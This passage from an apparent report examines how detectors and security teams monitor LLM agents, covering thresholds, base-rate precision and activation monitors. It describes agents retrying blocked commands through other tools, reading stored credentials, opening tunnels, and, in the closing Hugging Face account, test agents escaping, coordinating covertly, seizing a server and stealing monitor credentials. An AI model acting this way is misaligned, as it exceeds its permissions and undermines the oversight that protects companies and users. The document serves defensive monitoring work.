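Many failed runs end too soon after going wrong for that advantage to matter. In a collection of 1,882 runs from other researchers, 61% of the failed runs ended within three steps of going wrong. The monitor caught 4.8% of the failures in that collection when set to allow false alarms on 5% of healthy runs. In Dubey's own tests, it detected loops well in most cases but caught at most 20% of cases where the agent received the wrong document.

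The monitor also worked poorly on a different agent. When Dubey trained it on one model's runs and tested it on another's, it flagged 75% of the healthy runs and had an AUROC of 0.527. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen failed run scores higher than a healthy one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Retraining the monitor on the new model's healthy runs raised its AUROC to 0.885. Companies using this kind of monitor should expect to retrain it when they change an agent's model or tools.

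For some tasks, simple checks work better than statistical tests. Dubey wrote checks that recalculate a total from the tools' results and confirm that the agent made every required call. Together they caught 96% of failures in one set of runs, with no false alarms in 63 healthy runs. The monitor caught 54% and raised 11 false alarms. Dubey had designed the checks after looking at failures in those runs, but they also caught 93% of failures in a later set, again without a false alarm. Such checks could show whether the invoice agent copied an amount correctly, but not whether a thief had sent the invoice.

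### Choosing when to raise an alarm

Every detector that produces a score needs a threshold. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, July 2026) examines how to choose one. It compares a single fixed threshold with sequential tests, which weigh all the scores so far. Both methods use scores from a separate model that checks the output as it appears.

One way to set the fixed threshold uses n past outputs that people have labelled as safe. If a candidate threshold would flag F of them, it is acceptable when:

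(F + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ the chosen false-alarm rate

With 99 safe examples and a target false alarm rate of 5%, the threshold can flag at most four of the examples. With 19 examples it must flag none, and with fewer than 19 the method can't meet the target. The method keeps the false alarm rate below the target on average if future outputs resemble the examples.

The researchers tested these methods on solutions to maths problems and on conversations involving harmful requests. The fixed threshold was competitive with the sequential tests and usually raised alarms sooner, which is useful when an agent is about to send an email, for example. On the maths problems, it flagged wrong solutions about halfway through, while the sequential tests tended to catch more of them but much later.

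Detection depended heavily on the quality of the scores. On the maths problems, with false alarms allowed on about 30% of correct solutions, scores from a specialised checking model caught over 90% of the wrong ones, while the solving model's own confidence caught only about half. Schirmer and colleagues did not test tool calls, so their study supports trying a simple threshold first but doesn't show how well one would protect an agent. They also did not examine how many alerts a given false-alarm rate produces when attacks are rare.

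### When an accurate warning makes things worse

*The Intervention Paradox* (Vasudev, Russak and colleagues, 2026) found that interrupting an agent can do more harm than good, even when a detector correctly predicts that the agent is likely to fail. The researchers, from the AI company Writer, trained a small model to predict failure during a run, and it was very accurate (AUROC 0.94). When it predicted a failure, the system either undid the agent's last action and let it try again, or added a warning to the agent's text.

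The experiment tested three agents. On one set of questions, an agent using the MiniMax-M2.1 model succeeded 64% of the time when left alone and 38% of the time when the system undid actions. Another agent succeeded 70.3% of the time in both cases.

The result depends on how often interruptions rescue failing runs and how often they spoil successful ones:

change in success rate = p × r − (1 − p) × d

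Suppose an agent fails a share p of its tasks without help, and interruptions turn a share r of those failures into successes and a share d of the successes into failures. Interruptions help only if p is greater than d / (r + d).

In a trial with simulated household tasks, the agent failed 89% of the time. Interruptions rescued about 12% of the failures and spoiled about 56% of the successes. The formula gives 0.89 × 0.12 − 0.11 × 0.56, a gain of about 4.5 percentage points. The break-even failure rate was 82%, so an agent that failed only half its tasks would have done worse with interruptions. The estimate of d, the share of successes spoiled, is rough because the agent had so few successes, but the full test of 202 tasks also showed a small gain, of up to 2.8 points.

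Most of the harm on the question-answering tasks came from interruptions in the first two steps, when the agent was already on course for a correct answer. The agent often abandoned that answer and began an unnecessary search. In one experiment, it succeeded 57% of the time without interruptions, 51% when the trained predictor chose when to interrupt, and 49% with random interruptions at the same rate. The researchers calculated that even perfect prediction would have raised success by only 4 to 8 points.

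Dubey's study shows that interruptions can work under better conditions. When a check found an error, the system returned the agent to an earlier step and told it which check had failed. This rescued 45% of 55 failed runs, compared with 16% when the agent simply tried again. Across all 120 runs, success rose from 52% to 73%. The checks raised no false alarms, so the system never interrupted a successful run and d was zero.

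The explanation an agent receives when an action is blocked can also affect whether it tries again. Zheng and colleagues blocked unsafe actions and recorded how often agents reattempted them. Agents that were told only that the data had changed, and then reread a possibly outdated copy, tried again 48.2% of the time. Agents that were told which condition had failed and its current value tried again 1.6% of the time. The study used fairly small models, and the guard still had to block the remaining attempts.

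Security blocks have a different purpose from the interruptions that Vasudev and colleagues studied. If a detector stops the invoice agent from sending data to a thief, the block has succeeded even though the agent's task has failed. But blocking a harmless run can spoil work that would have gone well, just as those interruptions can. Vasudev and colleagues recommend measuring this harm in a trial of 50 to 100 tasks, with and without interruptions. A company could test a detector the same way by running identical harmless tasks in audit mode and in block mode, then comparing how many the agent completes.

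## Why a low false-alarm rate can still produce too many alerts

The detector in the earlier example of 1,000 emails had a precision of about 70%, but only because one email in 20 was hostile. If one in 1,000 were hostile, the same detection and false-alarm rates would give a precision of about 4%.

### Precision when attacks are rare

Bayes' rule gives precision, the chance that a flagged call is hostile, as:

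P(hostile | flagged) = P(hostile) × P(flagged | hostile) / P(flagged)

The detector can flag a call because the call is hostile, or flag a harmless call by mistake, so P(flagged) is the sum of those two probabilities. Let b be the share of calls that are hostile (the base rate), d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate:

precision = (b × d) / (b × d + (1 − b) × f)

Suppose a company's agents make 100,000 tool calls a day, of which 10 are hostile. The detector catches 95% of hostile calls and flags 1% of harmless ones:

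- True alarms: 10 × 0.95 = 9.5 a day
- False alarms: 99,990 × 0.01 ≈ 1,000 a day
- Precision: 9.5 / 1,009.4 ≈ 0.9%

An alert from this detector is informative because it raises the chance that a call is hostile from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 106. But about 99% of alerts are still false.

Catching more attacks barely helps. With a perfect detection rate, precision would rise only to 1.0%. Reducing false alarms has a much larger effect:

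| False-alarm rate | False alarms a day | Precision |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1% | 1,000 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 8.7% |
| 0.01% | 10 | 48.7% |
| 0.001% | 1 | 90.5% |

For an alert to have at least even odds of being real, false alarms can't outnumber the 9.5 true alerts. With 99,990 harmless events, the false-alarm rate can be at most 9.5 / 99,990, or just under 0.01%.

The argument dates from Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (1999), which concerned software that searches computer logs for break-ins. A later version, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), describes a small network that produces a million log records a day. If there are two intrusions a day and each affects 10 records, 0.002% of the records are hostile. Even if the software caught every intrusion, it would need a false-alarm rate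 of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. At 100 false alarms a day, only about 2% of its alarms would be real.

Axelsson assumed the number of intrusions because real figures were hard to get. The 10 hostile calls above are also an assumption, so a company should repeat the calculation with several plausible base rates.

Tests of agent detectors tend to hide this problem because so many of their cases are attacks. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) reviewed eleven evaluations and found that attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test cases. None of the evaluations varied that share. One of several detectors trained for the paper caught 77% of hijacked runs and flagged 19% of harmless ones. Half the runs in its test set were attacks, so about 80% of its alarms were correct. If 2% of runs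 were attacks, 7.6% of its alarms would be correct, with about 12 false alarms for every true one.

Precision also depends on which harmless runs the detector examines. The same detector flagged 12% of ordinary harmless runs but 39% of a set that was harder to tell from attacks. If 2% of all runs were attacks, its precision would be 11.7% with only ordinary harmless runs and 3.9% with only the harder ones.

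Detectors of agent failures have the same problem. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026), precision was at least 97% on a test set where 87% of runs had failed. Precision would fall to 25% if 5% of runs failed and to 6% if 1% did. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) reports the detection rate at a fixed limit on false alarms. It avoids the F1 score, a common measure that combines precision with the detection rate, because that score changes with the share of harmful cases.

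A company can raise the base rate by checking fewer calls. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) suggests limiting checks to high-value decisions. Suppose 5,000 of the 100,000 daily calls send data outside the company or change payment details, and these include 9 of the 10 hostile calls. A detector that checks only those calls would raise about 50 false alarms a day, and its precision would be nearly 15%.

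That estimate is probably too favourable. Calls that move data or money look more like attacks than other calls, so the false-alarm rate among them is likely to be higher than 1%. If it were 3%, precision would be about 5%. The detector would also never examine the tenth hostile call, which might be a knowledge search like the first step of the invoice theft.

### Counting alarms by call or by task

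A false-alarm rate also depends on the alarm unit, meaning whether alarms are counted per tool call, task, session or agent. A task usually contains many calls, and one false alarm can interrupt the whole task.

If each harmless call has a probability p of raising an alarm, and the calls are independent, a task of n calls passes without an alarm with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of at least one alarm is therefore:

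1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 5% and n = 10, this is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40%.

| Calls in the task | 1% per call | 5% per call |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 1.0% | 5.0% |
| 5 | 4.9% | 22.6% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 40.1% |
| 20 | 18.2% | 64.2% |

To interrupt no more than 5% of harmless ten-call tasks, the detector would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.5% per call.

Calls in the same task are rarely independent. If an unusual supplier name triggers one alarm, it may trigger another each time the agent uses the name. If either every call in a task raises an alarm or none does, the rate per task is the same as the rate per call. If no task has more than one alarm, the rate per task is the rate per call multiplied by the number of calls, up to 100%. For ten calls at 5% each, the rate per task can therefore be anywhere from 5% to 50%, and the only way to find it is to count the tasks that raise at least one false alarm.

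In Liu's test, for example, the classifier PIGuard flagged 29.5% of harmless tool results, and the 97 tasks had about 3.5 results each. If alarms were independent and all tasks were the same length, PIGuard would have stopped about 70% of the tasks. It stopped 59.8%, partly because task lengths varied and probably also because alarms clustered in certain tasks.

When false alarms cluster in the same tasks, a SOC that receives one alert per task can have much less work. Suppose the 100,000 daily calls belong to 10,000 tasks of ten calls each. At a false-alarm rate of 1% per call, the 1,000 false alarms would affect about 956 tasks if they were independent, but only 100 if they covered every call in each affected task. If each of the 10 hostile calls belongs to a different task, the precision of the per-task alerts would be about 1% in the first case and nearly 9% in the second.

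A company can avoid guessing the dependence between steps by setting the threshold on whole tasks. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2025) does this for a system that predicts whether an agent will fail. It records the highest score that each successful run reaches at any step, then chooses a threshold that few of these maximums exceed. Using the maximum accounts for long runs having more chances to reach a high score.

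### How many harmless cases a threshold needs

To set a threshold, a company scores cases that people have confirmed as harmless and picks a value that few of the scores exceed. If the sample is small, that value may be too low by chance.

Suppose the company wants a false-alarm rate of at most α. The most cautious threshold that the sample can supply is its highest score, with an alarm only for scores above that. This threshold is too low if every case in the sample happened to fall outside the top α of all harmless scores. One case does so with probability 1 − α, and m independent cases all do so with probability (1 − α)ᵐ. For 95% confidence, that probability must be at most 5%:

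(1 − α)ᵐ ≤ 0.05, so m ≥ log 0.05 / log(1 − α)

| Limit on false alarms | Independent harmless cases needed |
|---:|---:|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

*Neyman-Pearson (NP) classification algorithms and NP receiver operating characteristics (NP-ROC)* (2016) gives the same formula for classifiers in general. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes a shortcut that drug-safety researchers use, called the "rule of 3". If a side effect never occurs among n patients, the upper limit on its rate is about 3/n. Dividing 3 by the desired limit gives 60 cases for 5% and 300 for 1%, close to the exact figures.

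In the example of 100,000 calls, an alert is as likely to be real as false only when the false-alarm rate is near 0.01%. Certifying that rate takes about 30,000 independent harmless cases (the last row of the table), and few companies will have anyone to label that many.

The simpler method that Schirmer and colleagues tested needs only 19 cases for a 5% limit, but its guarantee holds only on average over many possible samples, and a company has just one. If the company used the highest of 19 scores as its alert threshold, there would be a 38% chance (0.95¹⁹) that its true false-alarm rate exceeded 5%.

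The cases must also be independent. Sixty tool calls from three tasks are closer to three cases than to sixty, and ten attempts at one task count as one case.

A larger sample of harmless cases also allows a lower threshold, which catches more attacks. With 59 cases and a 5% limit on the false-alarm rate, the threshold has to be the highest score. With 100 cases it can be the second highest, and with 372 it can be the twelfth highest. None of these sample sizes guarantees that the detector will catch any attacks, because the calculation uses only harmless cases.

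### A high AUROC with few detections

Researchers often summarise a detector by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a harmful case scores higher than a harmless one. The curve plots the detection rate against the false-alarm rate at every possible threshold.

AUROC doesn't change with the base rate, so it doesn't indicate precision. It also averages over thresholds that nobody would use. Suppose 8 of 100 harmless cases score higher than every harmful case and the other 92 score lower. The AUROC is 0.92, but the detector catches no harmful cases until the threshold allows 8% false alarms, at which point it can catch all of them.

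*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, Alibaba Cloud, 2026) found a similar gap in real monitors. Gao studied activation monitors, which are small classifiers that read the numbers a language model computes internally as it processes text. For comparison, Gao built monitors that used only the visible text and others that used both. Gao set each alarm threshold on separate harmless cases so that, with 95% confidence, the false-alarm rate would stay below 5% or 10%.

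The table shows the combined monitors' results in the four settings. LASR is a published set of requests for testing refusals, and ST-WebAgentBench tests agents that work through a web browser.

| Setting | What the monitor predicts | AUROC | Caught at 5% threshold | Caught at 10% threshold |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Models Under Pressure | Whether a request is high-stakes | 0.957 | 64.2% | 74.2% |
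| LASR | Whether a model will refuse a request | 0.935 | 71.9% | 78.2% |
| AgentDojo | Whether an agent will carry out an injected instruction | 0.799 | 2.6% | 57.9% |
| ST-WebAgentBench | Whether a browser agent will fail its task | 0.871 | No threshold | No threshold |

Gao required a detection rate of at least 80% at both thresholds, and no monitor reached it. ST-WebAgentBench had only 23 independent harmless cases for setting the threshold, fewer than the 29 needed for even a 10% limit on the false-alarm rate, so Gao set no threshold. The monitor raised no false alarms as a result, and Gao did not count that as a success.

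The AgentDojo results are the most relevant to prompt injection. The agent used a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, and the monitor scored it just after the agent had read a tool result containing an injection. One version of the monitor averaged the model's internal numbers over the whole request and had an AUROC of 0.92. At its 5% threshold, it caught none of the 38 harmful cases and raised no false alarms, because no score in the test crossed the threshold. At its 10% threshold, it caught four harmful cases.

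Other monitors, by contrast, raised more false alarms than intended. At thresholds meant to keep false alarms below 10%, an activation monitor that read only the end of the request flagged 14 of 75 harmless cases (18.7%), and the combined and text-only monitors each flagged 15 (20.0%). Gao calculated that 14 or more false alarms would occur by chance less than 0.2% of the time if the test cases resembled those used to set the threshold. A difference between the two sets is the more likely explanation, since they contained different user tasks.

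Gao counted false alarms and detections on AgentDojo by case, and the agent attempted each case ten times. A case counted as a false alarm if any safe attempt raised an alarm, and as a detection if any unsafe attempt did. Of the 82 cases, 31 had both safe and unsafe attempts, so they counted in both totals. The AUROC of 0.92 compares single attempts, so it doesn't measure quite the same thing as the zero out of 38.

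This unit suits a system that retries tasks, but Gao warns against applying the results to an agent that runs once or stops at the first alarm. When only the first attempt at each case was counted, the combined monitor caught 2 of 14 harmful cases at the 5% threshold, and the text-only monitor caught 5. Those numbers are too small to show which monitor is better, but they illustrate how much the choice of unit affects the results.

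Gao had also planned for at least 40 harmful cases and got 38, so the paper labels the AgentDojo test as having insufficient support. The test covered one type of attack and one small model, and many of the alarms came from the Slack tasks. Gao didn't measure the burden of reviewing alerts or blocking actions.

Activation monitors did help in the study's high-stakes test, where adding the internal numbers to the text raised detection at the 5% threshold from 38% to 64%. But the study also shows that AUROC is a poor basis for choosing an alarm. In one exploratory experiment on refusals, Gao trained a monitor specifically for low false-alarm rates. Its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the 10% threshold it caught more refusals (81% instead of 78%) and raised fewer false alarms. A similar attempt at 5% made detection worse.

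### When the agent, its tools or its tasks change

The guarantee on a certified threshold holds only while new harmless cases resemble the sample. If a company gives the invoice agent a new payment tool or starts to accept invoices in another language, harmless work looks different, and scores that used to be rare may become common.

Abbasi and colleagues measured how much a detector's false-alarm rate can change when tools change. They hid the names of known tools from their detectors, as if every tool were new, and left the thresholds alone. One detector's false-alarm rate rose from 19% to 66%, and another's from 4.5% to 74%. Neither had been trained with unknown tools, and both tended to treat them as a sign of attack. When the researchers also hid some tool names during training, the second detector's false-alarm rate stayed between 5% and 7%.

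That remedy doesn't help when the agent's work changes. A third detector, which reads the text of each step, flagged 0.1% of harmless runs in familiar areas. After training without any web tasks, it flagged 10.6% of harmless web runs. In the same test on banking tasks, it caught only 34.5% of attacks. An unchanged threshold can therefore overwhelm a SOC with alerts or miss most attacks. The runs were synthetic, and each area had entirely different tools, so most real changes should be milder.

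Updating the model can also affect monitors that read its internal numbers. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) updated two small models and left their monitors unchanged. After fine-tuning, which trains a model further on new examples, AUROC fell by at least 0.05 in 43% to 54% of tests, depending on the method. After quantization, which stores the model's numbers less precisely, AUROC fell that much in only 2% of tests. Duan recommends rechecking these monitors after every fine-tuning. Detectors that read only text and tool calls may also be affected, because a new model may plan differently. Dubey's monitor needed retraining after such a change.

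Adjusting a threshold until the number of alerts returns to normal is quick because nobody has to label cases, but it can hide a loss of accuracy. When Abbasi and colleagues tried this with 200 unlabelled runs from each new area, one detector still flagged 22% to 31% of harmless runs, and another caught only 12% to 27% of attacks.

A more reliable check uses new cases that people have confirmed as harmless. If the detector flags none of 59 independent tasks, the company can again be 95% confident that the false-alarm rate is below 5%. If it flags one, the company needs 93 tasks in total, with no further false alarms, to reach the same confidence. Staff also need to run test attacks, since a detector that has stopped working would also raise no false alarms.

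An invoice agent that handles 40 independent invoices a week needs about seven and a half weeks to produce the 299 cases. If its developers change its tools every month, live traffic alone will never provide enough cases to certify a 1% limit before the next change. They could run stored invoices through the updated agent in a test environment, but that wouldn't test how the detector reacts to a new kind of work.

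## What alerts about AI agents look like in practice

When attacks are rare, even an accurate detector raises mostly false alerts. In 2026, two security companies published figures showing the same imbalance in alerts that AI tools triggered at real companies. Much of the data comes from EDR and other general security software rather than detectors that examine an agent's prompts and tool calls, so it shows what a SOC receives once employees start using agents, even if the company hasn't connected a detector to those agents.

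### What set off 73,000 alerts

*When the Whole Company Adopts AI* (Fishbein, 2026) reviews about 16.9 million alerts from customers of Intezer, which sells automated alert triage (sorting alerts by whether they need attention). About 73,000 of the alerts, or 0.43%, concerned AI. These included alerts about commands run by coding agents, installers for AI apps, employees connecting ChatGPT to company accounts, and phishing emails that misused an AI company's name.

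| Category | Share | Approximate number | Meaning |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Noise | 94.1% | 68,700 | Legitimate activity set off a rule |
| Exposure | 5.8% | 4,200 | Nobody attacked, but someone used an AI tool in a way that an attacker could exploit |
| Attack | 0.02% | 15 | An attacker was at work |

The precision of these alerts is about 1 in 5,000 if only attacks count as real threats, and about 1 in 17 if exposures count too.

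The attacks were phishing emails, such as a payment request for an invented contract with Anthropic and a fake invitation to advertise on Gemini. None came through a company's own agent. In the most alarming case involving an agent, the code editor Cursor copied a process's memory with a technique that intruders use to steal passwords, though Fishbein thinks it was probably debugging.

The exposures are serious despite their small share. One agent copied the entire macOS keychain, Apple's store of passwords and keys, into a temporary file to get a single access token. An AI code editor used the employee's own account with a tunnel service to open a reverse tunnel, which makes a computer reachable from the public internet. Both agents took a risky route to a legitimate goal, and neither was under attack.

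The main exposure was a setting that lets a coding agent act without asking permission. Every case Fishbein sampled was ordinary development work, and agents running with this setting were also the largest source of false positives. A SOC still can't dismiss these alerts as a group, because nobody gets a chance to refuse if such an agent tries to run malicious code.

Severity labels were a poor guide to danger. One rule at one customer produced 55% of all "critical" verdicts. The rule flags Expand.exe, a Windows program that unpacks compressed files, as a sign that an intruder is moving tools between computers, but here a developer's coding agent was setting up its working environment. Because one customer contributed so many of these verdicts, other companies' alerts may not follow the same proportions.

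Intezer's software handled most of the alerts without a person. It rated 79.8% of them benign, closed 81.7% and sent 5.4%, or about 3,900, to an analyst. It flagged the rest for follow-up. Comparing these figures with Fishbein's categories reveals errors in both directions:

- At least 14.3% of the alerts (94.1% minus 79.8%) were noise that the software had rated suspicious or malicious.
- The software closed at least 1.9% of the alerts (81.7% minus 79.8%) without having rated them benign. Fishbein doesn't explain why.
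- Even if every alert sent to an analyst had concerned an exposure, about 300 exposures would not have gone to one.

Alerts about AI are increasing quickly, but Fishbein gives two growth figures without reconciling them. One is a 685% rise from February to June 2026, which makes June's figure 7.85 times February's. The other is 18-fold growth in six months. Fishbein considers reporting stable across regions only from February to June, and any six-month period includes at least one month outside that period, so part of the 18-fold rise may come from changes in reporting. The 685% figure is safer for planning. It works out to about 67% a month, less than the "doubling and tripling month over month" that Fishbein also mentions.

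Intezer has a commercial interest in showing that companies receive too many alerts for people to handle. Its data also cannot include attacks that set off no alert. The invoice theft, for example, would not trigger an EDR alert. The 0.02% is a share of alerts and doesn't measure how often attackers succeed against agents.

### Why rules written for human intruders fire on agents

Many EDR rules flag behaviour that used to be a good sign of an intruder. For example, employees rarely decrypt their browser's saved passwords from a command line, so a program that did this probably came from an attacker. Coding agents now do such things during ordinary work.

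Sophos' *When AI agents look like attackers* covers one week of agent activity on customers' Windows computers in June 2026. Sophos, which sells EDR software, counted the machines on which an agent's activity triggered a rule. Among rules that block an action, credential access accounted for 56.2% of the results and execution (running suspicious code) for 28.8%. Among silent rules, which only record activity, the largest groups were evasion, at 38.5%, and command and control (communication that resembles an intruder's contact with an outside server), at 34.0%.

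Sophos gives no totals, and the sample may be very small. The percentages for blocking rules fit a total as low as 73, with 41 in credential access and 21 in execution, but they also fit much larger totals. Sophos calls the data a "first-pass, short signal dump".

The credential rule that fired most often detects programs that decrypt a browser's stored credentials. In one case, Claude Code was using GStack, a popular set of add-on skills, to operate a web browser. The skill ran a command that decrypted protected browser data. Sophos considers the activity almost certainly harmless but says the rule was right to fire, because it was written to block this behaviour.

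Agents also respond to a block much as intruders do. OpenAI's Codex tried to download Python from its official website with certutil, a Windows certificate tool that attackers often misuse for downloads. Sophos blocked the command, and Codex tried again a second later with a different destination for the file. Ten minutes later, it tried certutil several more times and then switched to another Windows program, bitsadmin, which Sophos also blocked.

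When a program failed at one method and tried another, analysts used to take it as evidence of a person at the keyboard, since a simple malicious script would have stopped at the first failure. An agent switches methods just to finish its task, so one blocked action can produce a series of alerts that looks like a determined attack.

Some detection rules depend on how a command is written. More than five years ago, Sophos wrote one to catch attackers who disguised PowerShell commands with a certain kind of text formatting. Agents now produce similar formatting for harmless reasons, and Sophos has adjusted the rule.

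Other rules should keep firing because the action is dangerous whoever takes it. Sophos found Claude, running without permission prompts, closing browser processes and then running a script that read the browser's stored credentials. Claude also listed the entries in Windows' own password store. Even if a developer wanted this, the passwords may have ended up in the text that the agent sends to its model, or in a log. Sophos also blocked an attempt by Cursor to place a script in the folder of programs that Windows runs at startup, but could not determine what the script was for.

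Agents also make it harder to tell who was responsible. An agent on a laptop works with its user's account and permissions, so its actions appear in the logs as the user's. Fishbein points out that if employees knew nothing about suspicious activity on their computers, that used to suggest an attacker had taken over. Now it may only mean that an agent did something its user didn't notice, so analysts first have to establish whether an agent was involved.

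They can often do so from the process tree, a record of which program started which. The tree might show that Claude Code started a browser tool, which started PowerShell, but it would look the same if a hidden instruction on a web page had caused Claude Code to do it. Some of the activity the two companies judged harmless could therefore have come from a successful prompt injection. To rule that out, an analyst needs the user's request and the text the agent had read, which a hook or a detailed activity log can supply.

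### False alarms and benign triggers

SOC staff often call any alert that leads to nothing a false positive. Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022), in *99% False Positives*, interviewed security practitioners before coding agents were common and found that most such alerts were benign triggers. A benign trigger correctly reports the behaviour it was written to detect, but that behaviour is legitimate, whereas a false alarm in the strict sense reports behaviour that never happened.

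Alerts about agents include both kinds, as well as accurate alerts about legitimate work that creates a real exposure:

| Alert | What happened | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Ransomware activity | An employee installed the genuine Claude Desktop app | False alarm: there was no ransomware |
| Possible remote connection for an intruder | A Codex script looked for a free port on its own computer | False alarm: nobody connected from outside |
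| A program is decrypting browser credentials | Claude Code operated a browser for its user | Benign trigger: the decryption did happen |
| A Windows tool is downloading a program | Codex tried to fetch Python from the official site | Benign trigger: the agent did misuse the tool |
| A program is copying the keychain | An agent wanted one access token | Exposure: the copy put every stored secret at risk |

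Security engineers can prevent many false alarms by describing the dangerous behaviour more precisely in a rule. That doesn't work for benign triggers, because the rule already describes the behaviour correctly but lacks context, such as who asked for the action and whether the company allows it.

Fishbein's "noise" combines false alarms and benign triggers, so the 94.1% doesn't show how many of the rules were badly written. The line between noise and exposures is also a matter of judgement. Sophos's browser case could count as noise because the user probably wanted the agent to operate the browser, or as an exposure because the agent decrypted stored credentials to do it. A company that counts such cases as exposures would find more exposures in the same data.

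### The cost of ignoring alerts

Many SOCs already receive more alerts than they can investigate. Fuchs (2026), in *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs*, puts the number at more than 3,000 a day for an enterprise and cites a 2025 survey in which two-thirds of SOC teams couldn't keep up. Many organisations leave nearly half of their alerts uninvestigated.

At 3,000 alerts a day, Intezer's 0.43% would mean about 13 alerts about AI. That is manageable, but another rise of 685% would bring the number to about 100, nearly all of them harmless. Analysts could then develop alert fatigue, paying less attention because most alerts lead to nothing. An analyst who has closed 50 alerts about harmless PowerShell commands may close the one about the reverse tunnel just as quickly. Fuchs's figures show that analysts are short of time, but don't measure whether they also become less careful.

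Teams that can't investigate everything usually start with the alerts marked most severe, so they can miss incidents that begin with less severe ones. An earlier Intezer study of more than 25 million alerts of all kinds found that nearly 1% of confirmed incidents began with an alert marked low-severity or informational (Schonberg, 2026, *Alert fatigue is costing you*). On endpoints, such as laptops and servers, the figure was nearly 2%.

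These percentages are shares of incidents, not of alerts. Schonberg estimates that a typical organization with 450,000 alerts a year misses about 50 real threats. The Hacker News puts the figure at 54 and calls it 1% of the 450,000 alerts, but 1% would be 4,500. The estimate makes sense only if the organization has about 5,000 confirmed incidents a year, of which 1% begin with a low-severity alert.

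Schonberg also writes that 1.9% of low-severity and informational endpoint alerts were real incidents, which is different from saying that 1.9% of endpoint incidents began with such alerts. Suppose a company has 1,000 endpoint incidents and 100,000 low-severity endpoint alerts a year. If 1.9% of the incidents began with such alerts, the 100,000 alerts would include 19 incidents. If 1.9% of the alerts were incidents, they would include 1,900, more than the company's total. The reading in which 1.9% of incidents began with such alerts matches Schonberg's main finding, and it makes searching through low-severity alerts far less productive.

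The study also partly supports the use of severity labels, since about 99% of confirmed incidents began with an alert marked as more serious. Intezer sells the alternative, software that investigates every alert, and Schonberg works in its marketing department. Still, a missed incident can do serious damage, so a low-severity alert about an agent with access to payment records probably deserves more attention than the same alert about one that can only read a public website.

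An alert can also be closed too early. The Hacker News reports that Intezer scanned computer memory in 82,000 endpoint investigations and found 2,600 active infections. In 51% of those cases, the EDR software had already marked the threat as mitigated. The figures cover ordinary malware, but a SOC could make the same mistake with an agent if it closes the alert after one blocked tool call while the agent is still running.

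### How Hugging Face noticed the July 2026 break-in

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability, without the safeguards that OpenAI uses in its products. The accounts from both companies show how security teams handled alerts about agents, although these agents were not deployed to do a company's everyday work.

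OpenAI's technical report dates the compromise of Hugging Face's production systems to 11–13 July, a Saturday to Monday. Hugging Face wrote in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published that Thursday, that it had detected the intrusion "earlier this week", so detection took at most about five days.

Hugging Face uses a language model to sort its security data and separate real threats from everyday noise. The system flagged a compromise by connecting several signals, none of which revealed the attack alone. According to SANS, a security training organisation, the early probes each fell below the threshold for escalation. This is one case, but it illustrates how a SOC can use weak alerts without asking an analyst to investigate each one.

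After the attack, Hugging Face changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week. The change suggests the weekend had slowed the company's response, although the disclosure doesn't say how long the first signals went unanswered.

The investigation had to cover more than 17,000 recorded events. Hugging Face first tried commercial AI models, but their safety filters blocked the requests because the data contained real attack commands. It then ran an open-weight model, GLM-5.2, on its own servers and finished the analysis in hours. Hugging Face says this would usually take days. Running the model locally also kept stolen credentials inside the company.

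SANS reports that the agents had left test code in many places, and responders couldn't distinguish it from rootkits, programs that hide an intruder's presence. The responders rebuilt about a third of the company's infrastructure from clean copies. The SANS account comes from a co-author of a post-mortem that Hugging Face's response team reviewed.

### How OpenAI missed earlier warnings

Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion before it knew whose agents were responsible. By then, OpenAI had received several warnings about its agents, which *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) also describes. The table is based on OpenAI's report.

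| Date | What OpenAI noticed | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | A team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | Testing continued |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert about a scan of the research network | Responders traced the scan to ExploitGym and the message board; on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop |
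| 5 July | An alert followed the failure of an internal software server | Responders found that agents had taken control of the server and shut it down; hacking tests resumed on 7 July |
| 19 July | A monitoring tool raised an alert about unusual requests involving accounts and permissions | Responders investigated and soon stopped the ExploitGym tests |
| 20 July | Responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, and the two companies connected their investigations |

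The connection came 23 days after the first alert and 55 days after the team's observation in May. It also depended on information from Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of the credentials that OpenAI found and had come across the name of OpenAI's server in its own investigation.

Alert fatigue doesn't seem to explain the decision on 27 June, because responders investigated the alert and correctly identified its source. They may have regarded it as a benign trigger, since a hacking test is expected to produce network scans. The test explained the scan, but not why separate test runs were exchanging messages through a server meant for software packages.

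OpenAI also failed to combine what different people knew. Responders had identified the message board on 27 June, but OpenAI says that on 5 and 6 July the leaders responsible for detection and response did not know that it existed or that it was important. If the two alerts and the May observation had been in one incident record, the people who allowed tests to resume on 7 July would have had much stronger evidence of a continuing problem.

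Sabin reports that the agents could also read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring tool. An agent that can read a detector's credentials may be able to interfere with the detector, so a company needs to store those credentials where its agents can't access them.

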